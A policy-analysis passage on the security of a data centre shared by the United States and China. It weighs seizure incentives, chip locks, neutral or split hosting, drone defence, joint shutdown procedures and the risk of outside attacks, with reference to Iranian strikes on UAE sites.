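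Suppose 25 of the invented 40 comes from running the machines and 15 from what the owner would concede to get them back. A lock that stops the chips without harming them removes only the 25, so the threshold is 85/160, or 53%. Burning them out removes all 40 and brings the threshold back to 62.5%. But the victim of a reversible lock may recover its property. If that hope reduces its loss from a seizure from 60 to 45, the threshold with a lock becomes 85/145, or 59%. By these numbers, destroying the chips instead of locking them raises the threshold by about four points but gives up the easiest way to settle the dispute afterwards. Wiping the weights and only locking the chips seems the better compromise, provided that both sides have agreed where a protected copy of the weights is kept.

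Amazon customers who had no copy outside the damaged sites lost their data permanently. The Oxford proposal for a neutral data centre would leave a model's owner without a readable backup. That makes the model an effective hostage, but a single drone could destroy it even if both governments had kept their promises. In the earlier hostage example, a 15% chance of wrongful loss was enough to make any agreement impossible.

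### A neutral host or a site in each country

Putting the site in a third country keeps it out of reach of both partners' police. Suitable hosts are scarce, because few countries have a spare gigawatt of power, the trust of both rivals and no enemies of their own. The UAE has land, energy and money, but Beijing would hardly regard it as neutral, because it agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for American chips, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). A site there would also have been exposed to war. Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE, by the Journal's count, so even air defences that stopped 99% of them would have let 28 through.

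A neutral host also needs a reason to stay neutral. If it buys its chips only from the United States, only Washington can punish it for seizing the data centre. A host that needed something from each rival, such as American chips and Chinese power equipment, would have reason to avoid offending either.

The other approach puts equal sites in each country, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed for atomic plants. Suppose the first mover ended up with 20 because it had a few days' head start, and the victim ended up with 0 because it could at least seize the other site. The threshold would then be 80/100, or 80%. With no head start, each country would end up with half of the chips, and seizing first would never beat waiting. Equal sites do more than a perfect lock does in the starting example, and they work even if the locks fail.

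Two sites would cost more than one, since each needs its own power, cooling, guards and inspectors, and the partners could not easily combine them for a single large training run. KultureGeek's *Les Émirats vont disperser et fortifier leur mégaprojet de data centers IA* raises the same difficulty about data centres spread across the UAE, a small country, and it would be much worse with an ocean between the sites. Each government would also find it physically easy to seize the site it hosts, since its soldiers would already be in the country. Retaliation has to be quick for the scheme to work, so each partner would want its own troops within reach of the site it hosts, which would alarm the other.

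### Distance, concrete and air defence

An attack on a remote site would endanger fewer civilians, so a government may be less hesitant to order one. Brookings notes that training can take place almost anywhere because it doesn't have to answer customers quickly, so a remote site has few drawbacks beyond the need for power lines and the difficulty of persuading engineers to live there. What is nearby probably matters more than how remote the site is. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has targeted during the war. That would be a poor location for a joint project, since one partner's enemies would have reason to fire in its direction and that partner's soldiers would be next door.

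Emirati officials now seem to want to spread the five-gigawatt campus across the country instead of building it on a single 26-square-kilometre site, according to four people who spoke to Reuters. They are considering putting some of it underground, moving the most sensitive data into the mountains, and adding interceptors, jammers and blast-resistant concrete. Tehran Times, which has an obvious interest in the plan's failure, claims in *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* that splitting the campus multiplies its need for energy, guards and cooling. Some increase is plausible. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going ahead as planned.

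Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told EnterpriseAM that there are many ways to harden a data centre, but they are expensive. Brookings doubts that even reinforced buildings and air defences would reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones or protect the power supply. An underground site would also be much harder for one partner to destroy if the other seized it.

American crews could operate the interceptors, but Beijing would then worry about armed Americans at the site. Washington would worry about Chinese crews in the same way, and the host's own forces may not be good enough. A mixed crew is possible, but it would have only minutes to decide whether to fire, and requiring both sides to approve could delay it too long to stop an attack. Brookings also warns that, in the longer term, the United States could take on new commitments to defend data centres abroad, much as it worries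 about the chip factories in Taiwan.

### Foreign staff and an agreed way to shut down

Engineers from both countries would notice preparations that satellites miss, such as new locks on the doors or colleagues who stop turning up. But a withdrawal of staff is a useful warning only if staff are rarely withdrawn for other reasons. In April the Revolutionary Guards told employees of American technology companies in the region to leave their workplaces. A similar threat against a shared site could make the Americans leave, and Beijing would have to decide whether Washington was protecting its people from that threat or preparing its own attack.

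The partners could agree that when either government wanted to evacuate, both would first suspend the machines, which could then be restarted only with both keys. The two staffs would then leave together, while a few inspectors from each country stayed in a shelter. A government planning to seize a working data centre would be reluctant to suspend it first. Suppose it would do so only one time in ten, while an innocent government would do so nine times in ten. If Beijing started from the same 10% suspicion, seeing a proper shutdown would lower its estimate to about 1%.

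Other governments would learn the procedure too. If a threatening video were enough to make both partners stop work, Iran could halt a gigawatt of computing every month without launching anything. The rules would therefore need to limit suspensions, for example by keeping them short and following each with an automatic meeting. The partner that was behind in the race would also be tempted to exaggerate threats to trigger suspensions.

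Confusion after an actual strike is harder to plan for. Early reports of the March attack said only that unidentified objects had hit the building, causing sparks and a fire. People soon guessed that Iran was responsible, because a war had started the day before. If the same thing happened at a shared site in a tense but peaceful week, each partner would have to consider whether the other was responsible, and an outsider who wanted them to fall out might count on that. An agreement to examine the wreckage together, using radar records from both countries, would take little effort and might give cautious officials an argument for waiting a day before responding.

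### One place to protect or one place to take

People who favour a shared site can point to the 100 in the calculation. Each government gains from keeping the site open, has people inside who would see trouble early, and can stop the machines without force. Without a shared site, the two governments would watch each other's data centres from orbit and plan how to sabotage them, with less warning and more chance of misreading what they see. On this view, the rivalry is dangerous with or without the site, and the site gives both governments something to lose.

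The opposing view is that a shared data centre gives states one more thing to seize. A national data centre is hard for a rival to capture because that nation's army protects it, while a shared one is by design within reach of at least one rival. Sharing also puts both programmes in one building, and Winter-Levy calls data centres "soft targets" and observes that they are on Google Maps. A strike that would set back one country if it hit a national site would end the whole arrangement if it hit the shared one.

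Which view is right seems to depend more on whether locks can stop seized chips from running than on goodwill among the people at the site. If whoever seizes the chips can run them, 37.5% is a generous estimate of the threshold, because the prize in an AI race would probably be worth more than 40. If the locks work reliably, a partner or host gains little by seizing the chips, and the remaining danger comes mainly from outsiders, whom distance and joint ownership can partly deter. Engineers have not yet shown that such locks would withstand a state's efforts to break them, so the worse set of numbers applies to a large shared site built today.

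An attack by an outsider could also upset the balance between the partners, even if both had kept to the agreement. Under the earlier rule in which each country places 200,000 chips in joint custody, the United States keeps 879,000 at home and China keeps 31,000. China can use its share of the site while it runs. After a successful drone attack, China would have only its 31,000 chips at home, while the United States would have 28 times as many, and Chinese officials might well ask who had benefited. The treaty could require the United States to replace China's lost chips from its own stock, and China would be wise to insist on that clause before the site opened.
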